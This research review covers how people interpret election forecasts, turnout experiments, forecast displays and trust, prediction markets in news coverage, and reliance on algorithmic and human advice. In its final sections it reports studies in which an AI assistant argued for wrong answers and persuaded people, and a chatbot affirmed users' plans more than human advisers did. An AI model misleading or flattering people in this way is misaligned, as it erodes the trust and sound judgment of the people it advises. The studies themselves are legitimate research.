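|---|---|---|
| A will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| A has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| Answers consistent with the projection | 55% | 87% |

People who saw the 87% chance expected a landslide in a race that the polls put at 55 to 45. Across all the projections, people who saw only chances were also 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, about who would win than people who saw only vote shares.

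Some people confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% reported a vote share within one point of that number. This figure leaves out anyone who was confused but did not copy the number. More broadly, 38% of all respondents gave the same figure for the vote share and the chance of winning. For 17% of respondents that figure was 50%, which makes sense in a tied race. The other 21% gave two answers that cannot both be right.

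In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, Messing contrasts the 8.6% with 0.6% among people who saw only vote shares. But those people never saw the chance of winning, so 0.6% is how often someone gives that number by luck. The opposite mistake, reading a vote share as a chance, may be more common. People told that A would get 55% of the vote put A's chance of winning at about 60%, when it should have been 87%.

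The hosts of FiveThirtyEight's podcast used the same results against the paper. They pointed out that people underestimated the favorite's chances whichever projection they saw, and that the win probability brought them closer to the truth. Messing conceded that probabilities convey who will win slightly better than vote shares do, but replied that the paper was about confusion. Nate Silver also complained that the experiment had found people underconfident, and Andrew Gelman answered that he saw no evidence of this in the paper. There is evidence, since people gave a 70% chance to a candidate whose stated chance was 87%, although they were overconfident about the margin.

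The podcast hosts also asked how 55% of the vote, with a margin of error of 2 points, could equal an 87% chance. Messing explained that the team had simulated 20 polls whose results typically strayed from the average by about 4.5 points, and had calculated

P(win) = Φ((0.55 − 0.50) / 0.0448) ≈ 0.87

The margin of error, however, describes the average of all 20 polls, which is much more precise than any one of them:

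2.09 × 0.0448 / √20 ≈ 0.021

Someone who took "plus or minus 2 points" literally should have concluded that A was almost certain to win. A margin of about 9 points would have matched the 87%. The two projections were therefore not equivalent, but this probably made little difference, because people who saw the margin of error answered no differently from people who did not.

Gelman agrees that win probabilities confuse the public, but he thinks misreading is only part of the problem. If a candidate has 52% in the polls and the typical error is 2 points, journalists traditionally call the race a statistical dead heat, but the same figures imply an 84% chance of winning. Both descriptions are accurate, and even someone who understands probability perfectly has to reconcile them.

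### Chances and margins outside politics

People also misread chances outside elections. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, compared chances with expected margins in five studies and found that people treat a chance as the stronger forecast, even when the two are statistically equivalent. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes one of their examples, an October 2017 basketball game in which forecasters gave the Golden State Warriors an 84% chance of beating the Washington Wizards and an expected margin of 10 points. The two forecasts are consistent if results typically differ from the expected margin by about 10 points. People who saw the 84% chance overestimated the margin, while people who saw the 10-point margin underestimated the chance of a win. Those who saw the chance also bet more money on the game,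 regardless of how much they knew about basketball.

In an expanded version of the research, Urminsky and colleagues gave 1,163 people online a forecast of the 2016 presidential election. Those who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning guessed that she would get 60.5% of the vote, while the forecast share was 52.6%. The pattern also appeared in an experiment about drawing balls from an urn, where the researchers could make the two kinds of forecast exactly equivalent.

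Publishing the vote share alongside the chance of winning helps only a little. When Westwood and colleagues showed people both numbers, 2.1% reported the chance as the vote share, compared with 8.6% of those who saw the chance alone. But 34% still gave the same figure for both, and their estimates of the chance of winning were less accurate than those of people who had seen only the chance.

### Whether lopsided odds keep voters at home

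Clinton said after her defeat that some people had apologized to her for not voting because they thought she did not need them. The theory behind this worry is a standard formula in political science. A person should vote if

P × B + D > C

where P is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost in time and trouble. A forecast of 99% tells supporters of either candidate that P is practically zero.

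Westwood and colleagues tested this in a game with 1,171 people. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams in each of five rounds. They saw their team's projected vote share and chance of winning, both chosen at random, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%.

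Players voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50% in either direction. Turnout was 3.4 points lower at 70% than at even odds, and 6.9 points lower at 90% (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). In follow-up games, turnout did not depend on whether the group had a handful of players or several hundred. Players seemed to judge only whether a vote might matter, without calculating their chance of being decisive.

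The researchers detected no effect of the projected vote share, but they could have missed one because the vote share never moved more than 10 points from 50%, while the chance of winning could move 40 points or more. The estimated effects per point were similar (−0.13 for the vote share and −0.17 for the chance of winning), but the vote-share estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Win probabilities may discourage voters mainly because they are much further from 50% than vote shares are.

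A later game, reported in *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024), showed a different pattern. In it, 498 people from swing states each played through ten simulated presidential elections, and turnout rose steadily with the chances of a player's own candidate. Among players who saw one of the displays, turnout was about 9% when their candidate had a 15% chance of winning and 97% when the chance was 85%.

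The rules of this game explain the difference. Voting cost one token, worth ten cents. A player whose candidate won earned five tokens after voting and three after abstaining, and a player whose candidate lost gave up two tokens either way. Voting therefore left a player one token better off after a win and one worse off after a loss, for an average gain of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

tokens, where p is the candidate's chance of winning. The gain is positive whenever p is above 50%, so a vote in this game was a bet on the favorite. A third of the players said they had decided by the probability, and one explained that they voted when the chance was over 50%. In the game that Westwood and colleagues designed, voters and abstainers earned the same from a win, which is closer to a real election. Yang and colleagues themselves warn against generalizing from their turnout results.

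Both are games, and evidence from real elections is indirect. In the Pew survey, about 93% of people said they would vote whatever projection they saw. Messing's team replied that people can say this in a survey without giving anything up, which is why they built a game in which players had to pay to vote. Urminsky's team also found no significant difference in voting intentions, but its four studies had only 854 people in total, too few to rule out a small effect.

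Westwood and colleagues also cite research on what voters do when they know more about the result. Turnout in French overseas territories was 12 points lower when people there voted after the release of exit polls. Telling Americans by telephone that a race was close raised turnout, but telling them by postcard did not. In national surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 points less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. But an exit poll is much stronger evidence of the result than a forecast, and people who expect an easy win may differ from others in ways the surveys did not record. Messing acknowledged that the team had not analyzed real election returns.

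Gelman doubts that such a small influence could have a large effect on behavior, though he notes that a close election might not need one. He imagined that people who follow forecasts are 5% less likely to vote and that two-thirds of them are Democrats. If followers make up a share f of the voters in a state, the Democrat then loses

0.05 × (2/3 − 1/3) × f

of the margin, or about 1.7 points if everyone follows the forecasts. Clinton lost Wisconsin by 0.8 points, so nearly half of its voters would have had to be followers for this to explain her defeat there. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, and about one voter in eight would have been enough. She needed both states and Pennsylvania, which she lost by 0.7.

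The harm from misreading is also limited. In a close race the chance stays near 50%, and people misread it only slightly. They misread it badly when a race is lopsided, but an enormous number of them would have to stay home to change the winner. A forecast could swing an election only if it was confident about a race that was actually close, as the forecasts of 98% and 99% were in 2016. Overconfident forecasters may therefore be more to blame than the percentage format.

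### Displays and trust

Forecasters can replace or supplement a percentage with a picture. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a model of 33 governors' races in the 2022 midterms and a website to publish its forecasts. They surveyed 1,327 people in 15 states. Of these, 1,020 came back before the election to look at their state's forecast, and 884 returned after the election.

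Each person saw one of four displays. The first was a single dot plot of 100 dots, each standing for one possible result, so 73 dots on one side meant a 73% chance. The second had a separate dot plot for each candidate. The third showed each candidate's likely range of votes as a shaded bar. The fourth was an animation of balls bouncing down a board of pegs, as in the television game Plinko, with a taller board for a more uncertain race.

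The researchers measured trust with ratings from 1 to 7. They averaged ratings of accuracy, fairness, reliability, trustworthiness and understandability into "cognitive" trust, and ratings of faith and personal attachment into "affective" trust. Cognitive trust rose by 0.5 points after people saw a forecast that favored the Democrat, and by 0.8 after one that favored the Republican. But the survey before the forecast asked about election forecasts in general, and the survey after it asked about the forecast people had just seen, so the change of question may explain some of the rise.

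The differences between displays were smaller. When a Republican was the favorite, people who saw the shaded bars gave cognitive trust ratings 0.29 points higher than people who saw the bouncing balls. Some viewers thought the balls made the forecast look random or unscientific. The single dot plot raised trust the most after the election, but it also widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The display with two heaps confused more people and seemed to narrow that gap.

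People's written explanations are more informative about how they judge an opaque forecast. Before the election, the most common reason for trusting it, given in a quarter of the answers, was that it agreed with what they already believed. After the election, the most common reason was that it had matched the result (38%). Only 6% of the answers before the election mentioned scientific methods. Mouse-movement records suggest that more than 60% of visitors may never have scrolled down to the explanation of how the model worked. About one answer in ten said the forecasters had an immoral purpose, such as influencing the vote.

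Nevada was the only state where the model favored the loser. Yang and colleagues estimated that this miss lowered cognitive trust in the forecasters by 0.28 points and affective trust by 0.22, compared with a correct forecast there. These drops are small, but we cannot infer from one state how a series of misses would affect trust.

*In Dice We Trust* was the team's study of trust over several elections. Players saw a professional-looking forecast for an imaginary 2028 race, learned who won, and then rated the site's accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness. Two of the ten favorites lost, roughly the historical rate. Players also chose which of two or three websites to use for the next election, which the researchers used as a behavioral measure of trust.

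Ratings hardly differed between displays, but players' choices did. By the last election of the first experiment, 44% of players chose a plain text summary ("wins 85 in 100 outcomes"), 37% the dot plot and 18% the shaded bars. Players chose the dot plot over the bouncing balls by 66% to 34% in the second experiment, and text over the dot plot by 56% to 44% in the third. Bars had done best in the midterm study, so the ranking may depend on the setting or on how researchers measure trust.

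Choosing a website is also an odd measure of trust in this experiment, because every site used the same ten forecasts and none was more accurate than another. Even so, 22% of players mentioned accuracy when asked how they had chosen. Players were more likely to pick a display again when its last forecast had named the winner. They were rewarding luck, as people do when they judge a real forecaster by one election.

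Yang and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the effect of a miss on trust. One marked the actual result on the original display, so that viewers could see the model had allowed for it. The other deliberately exaggerated the uncertainty, on the theory that people treat a 71% chance as nearly certain. It roughly doubled the spread of the forecast, with a note explaining the change, so that an 85% chance would appear as about 70%. Neither made much difference on average.

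The theory behind the second method seems to conflict with the Pew survey, where people read an 87% chance as 70%. But people may name a cautious number when a researcher asks for one and still act as if the favorite will win. If so, a forecaster who adjusts the published number to correct one habit could make the other worse.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often worry that the public will see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, some people read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also got a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number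 "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other groups read about tigers in India or global temperature.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. Over all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the writers.

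Doubling the width of the range did not make people think the number was less certain, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. Most did not notice the word "estimated". Opinions about immigration affected how much people trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to a range.

The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a story on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and others added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not fall detectably.

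*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries in spring 2020, using figures on how often older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

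A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, is closer to forecasting. Half read an estimate of current daily deaths, and half read a projection for the coming week, such as 591 a day with a range from 371 to 1,081. People found the projection more uncertain but trusted it no less. Adding the range did not significantly change trust in either number, but the vague sentence again lowered trust in the number.

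An average near zero could come from opposite reactions that cancel out. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of people, and dishonest or incompetent to 8% to 20%. A forecaster who publishes a range can expect some people to think less of them for it, even if most do not.

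The experiments do give forecasters a practical reason to state uncertainty in numbers, since a range reduces trust very little and a vague warning reduces it more. It is less clear that this applies to a win probability. A range around a death toll expresses uncertainty about a quantity, but "70%" already expresses uncertainty about the result, and a range of 60% to 80% would add uncertainty about the probability itself. None of the experiments tested ranges around probabilities, and none measured how people felt after a projection turned out wrong.

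### Forecasts that people act on

People have a reason to understand weather forecasts correctly, and frequent chances to learn how. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reviews experiments by Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington, including one by Joslyn and LeClerc in 2012. Well-calibrated probabilities improved people's decisions about the weather and increased their trust in the forecast. Joslyn and Savelli also found that people given only a single predicted temperature still expect it to be off by some amount, and many expect errors in a particular direction without good reason.

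Wording made a large difference to how well people used a probability. In one experiment, people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few mistakes when given the probability of winds above 20 knots and far more when given the probability of winds below 20 knots, although either number can be worked out from the other. Pollsters and modelers create a similar mismatch between the number and the question when they give the chance of winning to somebody who wants to know how close the race is.

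Researchers disagree about whether "1 in 10" is easier to understand than "10%". Westwood and colleagues cite evidence that people understand frequencies better, but one of the weather experiments found the opposite. Raftery takes the weather results as proof that ordinary people can use probabilities. But he helped build the forecasting website that the experiments informed, and someone deciding whether to protect plants from frost has a more definite question than someone following an election.

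Sometimes the best probability forecast is a single number chosen for the decision. Raftery's example is the quota for bowhead whales that Inuit communities may hunt. Scientists were unsure how many whales hunters could take each year without shrinking the population, so they recommended a figure they thought had only a 5% chance of being too high, rather than publishing only their best guess. Officials mostly ignored the rest of the calculation, set the quota slightly below that figure, and kept to the method for ten years while the whale population grew.

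### What the experiments leave out

Hardly any of these studies asked people to choose between forecasters. Participants saw one projection, or several versions of the same one, with no market price or disagreeing commentator to weigh against it. The forecasts in the voting game were random numbers, so players could not have learned which ones to trust. People following a real election see a forecast repeatedly over months, and headlines and friends interpret it for them. Messing accepts that his team's experiments cannot measure how those influences combine.

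Most participants also joined for pay and had little to lose. Yang and colleagues paid $1.50 to $2 for each survey in 2022, and Westwood's players risked a few dollars a round. Money seems to make people more attentive. After each round of Westwood's game, players had to repeat the probability they had seen, and of those who gave valid answers, 197 got it wrong at least once. Some of the confusion in the Pew survey may have been carelessness that a voter with more at stake would avoid. People who join such studies may also differ from the public. In the 2022 study, 77% of those who stayed to the end said they had voted, compared with a national turnout of 46%.

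Westwood and colleagues describe a case in which a forecast may have influenced traders. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts incorrectly and, at about 8:15 p.m., put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House at 60%. PredictIt's price for a Republican House rose above 50 cents, and yields on US government bonds briefly jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought the bond market was reacting to the prospect of a Republican House, since little else was happening at that hour. The traders may have been following the forecast or may have misread the same early counts themselves.

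## Whom people say they trust and whose forecasts they follow

People also judge a forecast by who made it. Pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust polls and prediction markets, and psychologists have measured how much people change their minds after advice from a person or a machine. What people say about a source is often a poor predictor of whether they follow it.

### What people tell pollsters

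Four days before the 2026 midterms, Politico published a PF Global survey in which only 25% of Americans said that political surveys correctly estimate votes (Political Wire, *Americans Don't Trust Polls*, 2026). In August, Rasmussen Reports had found that 28% trusted political polls and that half of voters did not trust most of them (*Only 28% Trust Political Polls*). The Politico question sets a high standard, because someone who knows how far polls have missed in recent elections could deny that they estimate votes "correctly" and still think they are the best guide to a close race.

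*民调：仅25%美国人相信政治民调能准确预测选票结果* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that about 41% of respondents to the Politico survey thought polls tend to underestimate one party or the other. About two in five of Trump's 2024 voters thought polls usually underestimate Republicans. Those voters had a reason, since polls understated Trump's support in all three of his elections, though not Republican support in the 2022 midterms. Vice President JD Vance said he tells people to ignore polls because they discourage voters, a worry that assumes some voters believe them.

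Americans know less about prediction markets, and most who have an opinion think the markets do more harm than good. In April 2026 the survey company Verasight asked 2,000 adults whether the markets cause "more benefit or more harm to society", and 45% said more harm, 17% said more benefit and 38% were not sure (Verasight, *What Americans think about prediction markets*, 2026). Verasight sponsored the survey itself. For 31% of respondents, the survey was the first they had heard of prediction markets, which probably explains many of the "not sure" answers.

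*Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) reports on an Ipsos survey of 4,506 adults, conducted for Reuters between September 30 and October 5, 2026. In the survey, 60% opposed using prediction markets to bet on elections, 13% supported it and 24% were unsure. Majorities of both parties were opposed. Kalshi called the poll biased and complained about leading questions on "betting on war". The questionnaire asked about military actions but never used the word "war", and it described the markets as a way to "wager money on the outcome of real-world events". Kalshi's stronger objection was that the poll did not measure how familiar people were with the markets.

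The wording of the question affects the answer. A month before its April survey, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about "betting money, or investing" in the outcome of events such as elections. *Keeping event betting adults-only is Americans' most common stance* (2026) reports that 42% wanted it legal for adults only, 14% wanted it to stay legal and 21% wanted it banned. The word "investing" may have raised support for legal betting, because few people would choose it themselves. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* (2026) cites another Ipsos poll, for the American Institute for Boys and Men, in which 61% said these contracts were closer to gambling and 8% said closer to investing. The Reuters and Verasight results are compatible, since a person can oppose betting on elections without wanting to outlaw it.

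People can disapprove of a market and still believe its prices, so a pollster has to ask about belief directly. Talker Research did so for Scripps News in April 2026, in an online poll of 2,000 registered voters. Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* reports that 56% did not trust the markets to predict events accurately and 44% did. The two shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure, although 57% knew little or nothing about the markets.

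Scripps News also asked about insider trading. Among its youngest adult respondents, 67% trusted the markets to predict accurately and 62% worried about insiders profiting from them, so at least 29% held both views (67 + 62 − 100). The two views are compatible, because a bet based on inside information is unfair to the other traders but moves the price toward the truth. The Justice Department has accused an American soldier of making such a bet, using classified information to bet on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

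Trust in the company that runs a market is a third attitude. *Americans pledge trust in prediction markets and sportsbooks* (Axios, 2026) reports that Polymarket scored 73.9 out of 100 for trust in a Harris poll on corporate reputation and ranked above Ford and Disney overall. That score is not evidence that people believe the odds. The published figures also need caution, because the betting company DraftKings scored 70 overall but 74.5 among women and 71.9 among men, and an average of two groups cannot be lower than both.

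Many people read prediction-market odds without betting. Paradigm (2026), an investment firm that favors prediction markets, paid for a survey of 1,008 likely voters in February. In it, 19% said they only read the odds for information, 11% said they only bet, and 6% said they did both, so 25% read the odds and 17% bet. Both totals may be too high, because the pollster recruited from online panels, whose members may use betting apps more than other people do. In the Reuters survey, only 7% said they had bet money on a prediction market.

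These pollsters asked about polls or markets, but none asked whether people trust a statistical election model or a television commentator, so the surveys don't show how people rank models, markets and commentators.

### How market odds reached the news

People can now see market odds without visiting a market, because news organizations publish them. CNN and CNBC signed deals with Kalshi in December 2025. In *How Kalshi infects the news*, Rupar and Legum (2026) counted 58 articles that CNBC had published by July 2026 that did little more than point to a Kalshi market. Since April, CNBC had employed a reporter to write them. One headline said traders expected Spencer Pratt to reach the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, but he did not.

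CBS News announced on September 30, 2026, that it would show Kalshi's prices beside its own polling. The network calls Kalshi its "prediction market sponsor," a phrase quoted in the title of *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026). On the page for its video *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026), CBS discloses that Kalshi sponsors the use of Kalshi data in the network's election coverage. Skydance has owned both CBS News and CNN since October 6. Stations owned by CBS also carried DraftKings branding through election night, and *CBS' DraftKings Gamble* (LoGiurato, 2026) reported that this worried people inside the company.

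When a news organization reports a forecast, that is ordinarily some evidence of the forecast's quality, because an editor has judged it. It is much weaker evidence if the forecaster has paid for the space. Vincent, in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, calls these deals "paid sourcing" or "brand placement". Rupar and Legum found that CNN and CNBC only sometimes told viewers about the financial relationship.

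Market odds also appear next to poll results that look similar but measure something else. In the summer of 2026 a poll of likely voters in Maine put the Democratic Senate candidate ahead by 49% to 46%, while Polymarket gave Democrats a 68% chance of winning the seat, as Tufts Now noted in *Could Prediction Markets Replace Election Polling* (2026). The two numbers agree if the final margin typically differs from such a poll by about 6.4 points:

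Φ(3 / 6.4) = Φ(0.47) ≈ 0.68

Many people confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their vote share. A viewer who does this and sees 49% and 68% on the same screen will read the market's 68% as a forecast of a landslide.

Some journalists object to publishing odds at all. Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, told the Columbia Journalism Review for *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) that a price is "the conventional wisdom of the type of people who put bets on elections", who are not a representative sample. Morris told the same magazine that news organizations were accepting the odds uncritically. In *Why we trust real polls over prediction markets*, Morris and Nir add that Polymarket's users tend to be young, male and Republican-leaning. The objection deserves an answer, even though Morris publishes a rival forecast and so has a reason to find fault with markets.

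An unrepresentative crowd can still set a good price, as Kalshi's 2024 trading suggested, if the people who move it are well informed. Vincent cites research on 1.72 million trading accounts in which 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. The Columbia Journalism Review's other complaint, that nobody can audit a price, is stronger, because a reporter can at least check a pollster's sponsor, sample and past errors.

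Thin trading makes this worse. According to an August 2026 analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, 80% of Polymarket's markets on congressional races had trades from fewer than 100 accounts each. Sataua, who reports the analysis, adds that the top 1% of accounts made up 68% of the trading volume. When a network shows the odds for a single House race, those odds may reflect the trades of only a few dozen people.

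Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter on the industry, thinks prediction markets deserve a place in journalism, with caveats, because they add information in real time. The evidence supports this more for sudden events than for ordinary polling news. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, has barred its journalists from using the markets because they could bet on stories they know about before the public does.

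After the midterms, Kalshi's chief executive claimed that the market had beaten the "elites". *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports forecasters' complaint that the company was selling a track record that largely belonged to others. They had a point, because traders appear to have relied heavily on polls in 2026. While 44% of Americans say they trust markets to predict accurately, only 25% say polls estimate votes correctly. The questions were different, so the gap is only suggestive, but some people who distrust polls may be relying on them indirectly through the markets.

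### Measuring how far people follow advice

Psychologists avoid relying on what people say by measuring how far they move. In the judge-adviser design, a person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an adviser and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's number that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

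Suppose a voter thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning, sees a model's forecast of 80%, and settles on 60%. The voter's weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the voter ignored the model and 1 if the voter adopted its forecast. The λ in Rasooly and Rozzi's account of traders is the same quantity, and it governs how far a trader moves toward the market price.

The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the errors of the judge and the adviser are independent and lean in no particular direction, the best weight is

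s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the judge's error and a is the adviser's. Two equally good forecasters should meet halfway. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large, the judge should move 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 of the way. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, assume that people follow this rule using the accuracy they believe each source has, so a weight measures how good they think the adviser is. Research on advice has repeatedly found that people move only part of the way and give their own first guess extra weight.

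### Aversion, appreciation and what separates them

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, on matters such as how well applicants would do in a business degree. People who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had seen nothing, even when they had watched it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Many commentators reacted to election models in much the same way after 2016.

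In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore used the judge-adviser design, in which people make an estimate, receive advice and then revise. Ordinary people moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Their tasks included estimating weights from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

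The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants judged an algorithm they had not seen fail, whereas participants in the earlier study turned against an algorithm after watching it err. People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or a stranger's. Neither result shows that trust in machines is a fixed trait.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain why people prefer AI in some cases and humans in others. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. When both conditions held, the average preference for AI was 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27). Otherwise, people preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations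 (d = −0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of people judging an AI would rate it above the average rating for humans in the first case, and about 31% in the second.

An election forecast needs no tailoring, since everyone wants the same number. By this theory, people's acceptance of a model should depend on whether they think it forecasts better than a human. That is plausible, but a layperson who cannot inspect the model must still decide how capable it is.

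Effects also vary widely around the average. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80% of new studies run under the favorable conditions would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion. Whether a task called for logic or emotion did not explain the results. Appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behavior, and stronger for physical robots than for software. Both findings suggest that people will follow an election model less than their opinion of AI would imply. The articles in the review date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about chatbots that people use every day.

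In earlier studies that used several clues to predict a result, as an election model does with polls and economic data, people preferred algorithmic forecasts until they saw outcomes, and human ones afterward. Studies in which people extended a line on a chart found the reverse. Harvey and De Baets suspected that the difference came from method, because the first group of studies asked people to choose between forecasts and the second measured how far people took advice. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025), they asked people to choose between forecasts of a charted series, and the results matched those of the first group.

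In a second experiment, people received guidance on how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were, and this could remove the effect of feedback altogether. In further experiments, the labels on the forecasts also influenced people's choices. If an election model has a long enough record, the forecaster can show it beside today's number, which gives readers less reason to judge the model by the last race it got wrong.

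### Advice from language models

People now also get advice from systems built on language models. Liu and Sinchaisri studied whether people follow these systems, which is a separate question from whether the systems forecast well. In their game, 69 university students acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. Each student made a forecast, saw advice labeled as coming from a municipal AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then revised the forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

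They measured reliance in two ways:

| Label on the advice | Weight fitted to all rounds together (95% interval) | Average weight of advice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) | 0.44 |

The first measure puts the company's AI ahead, while the second puts the human expert ahead. The order changes because the first measure gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the student's own forecast. Suppose a student ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 70 units toward advice that is 100 units away. The average weight on the advice is 0.35, but the fitted weight is about 0.69. Because the intervals are so wide and the order depends on the measure, the experiment gives no good reason to think students favored any of the three. Each label also came with different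 tasks in a fixed order, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

The size of the weights is more informative than their order. By giving advice a weight of 0.65, students acted as if the adviser's typical error were about three-quarters of their own. When they saw advice from both AI systems at once, they still gave their first forecast 35% of the weight. Their average error fell from 69 to 46 over the first eight rounds of advice.

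Students also got the advice less often when it took more effort. In some rounds they had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's number. They got it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 25% with a ten-character one, and 20 of the 69 students never did. The codes grew longer as the game went on, so fatigue may explain part of the drop. Still, a number shown on CNN is likely to reach people who would never pay to see Silver Bulletin's model, whichever forecast is better.

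Partial trust also tempts an adviser to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes a candidate has an 80% chance, the audience thinks 50%, and the audience moves 0.65 of the way. An honest forecast leaves the audience at 69.5%. To bring people to 80%, the forecaster would have to say

50 + 30 / 0.65 ≈ 96%

Liu and Sinchaisri prove that an adviser who knows the audience's starting belief, and cares only about where it ends up, does best by overshooting in this way. Scoring forecasts discourages overshooting, but a pundit without a scored record doesn't face that penalty. If the true chance is 80%, forecasting 96% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.186.

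People can rate an adviser as more trustworthy without being more influenced by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026) gave people a ticket for a £97 lottery prize and asked how much of the prize they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot far more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), with roughly four in five rating it above the human average. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

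One explanation is that the chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same amount, £36.70 and £35.90. The chatbot also affirmed its users' plans more often, in 87% of conversations against 47% for human advisers. An adviser can earn a high rating by agreeing with someone, without changing that person's decision. But the 572 participants include the human advisers. Splitting a prize with a charity also has no correct answer, so the result applies to forecasting only by analogy.

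*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that have correct answers. People answered 30 two-option puzzles in science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that was instructed to argue for the right answer, the wrong one or a mixture. The puzzles were hard. Students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants could seldom check the advice against their own knowledge.

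The assistants persuaded people this often:

| | Assistant with a record of right answers | Assistant with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

People learned to trust the good assistant more than the bad one when they got feedback, but could not tell the two apart without it. Jones and colleagues judged the two equally persuasive in the bottom row, so the bad assistant's 10-point advantage there is not evidence that people prefer wrong answers. People relied heavily on the assistants at first and lost trust only when they saw mistakes. In a later experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so this result doesn't show how a chatbot would compare with a known expert.

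Participants in this experiment got feedback within minutes. People who follow forecasts of presidential elections get it once every four years, so their situation is much closer to the bottom row of the table, where a fluent adviser with a terrible record persuades as well as one with a perfect record.

### The comparison nobody has run

No published study appears to have given the same people forecasts of one event from a model, a market and a pundit and measured which they followed. Surveys cover one source at a time. The experiments on advice compare algorithms with people but leave out market prices.

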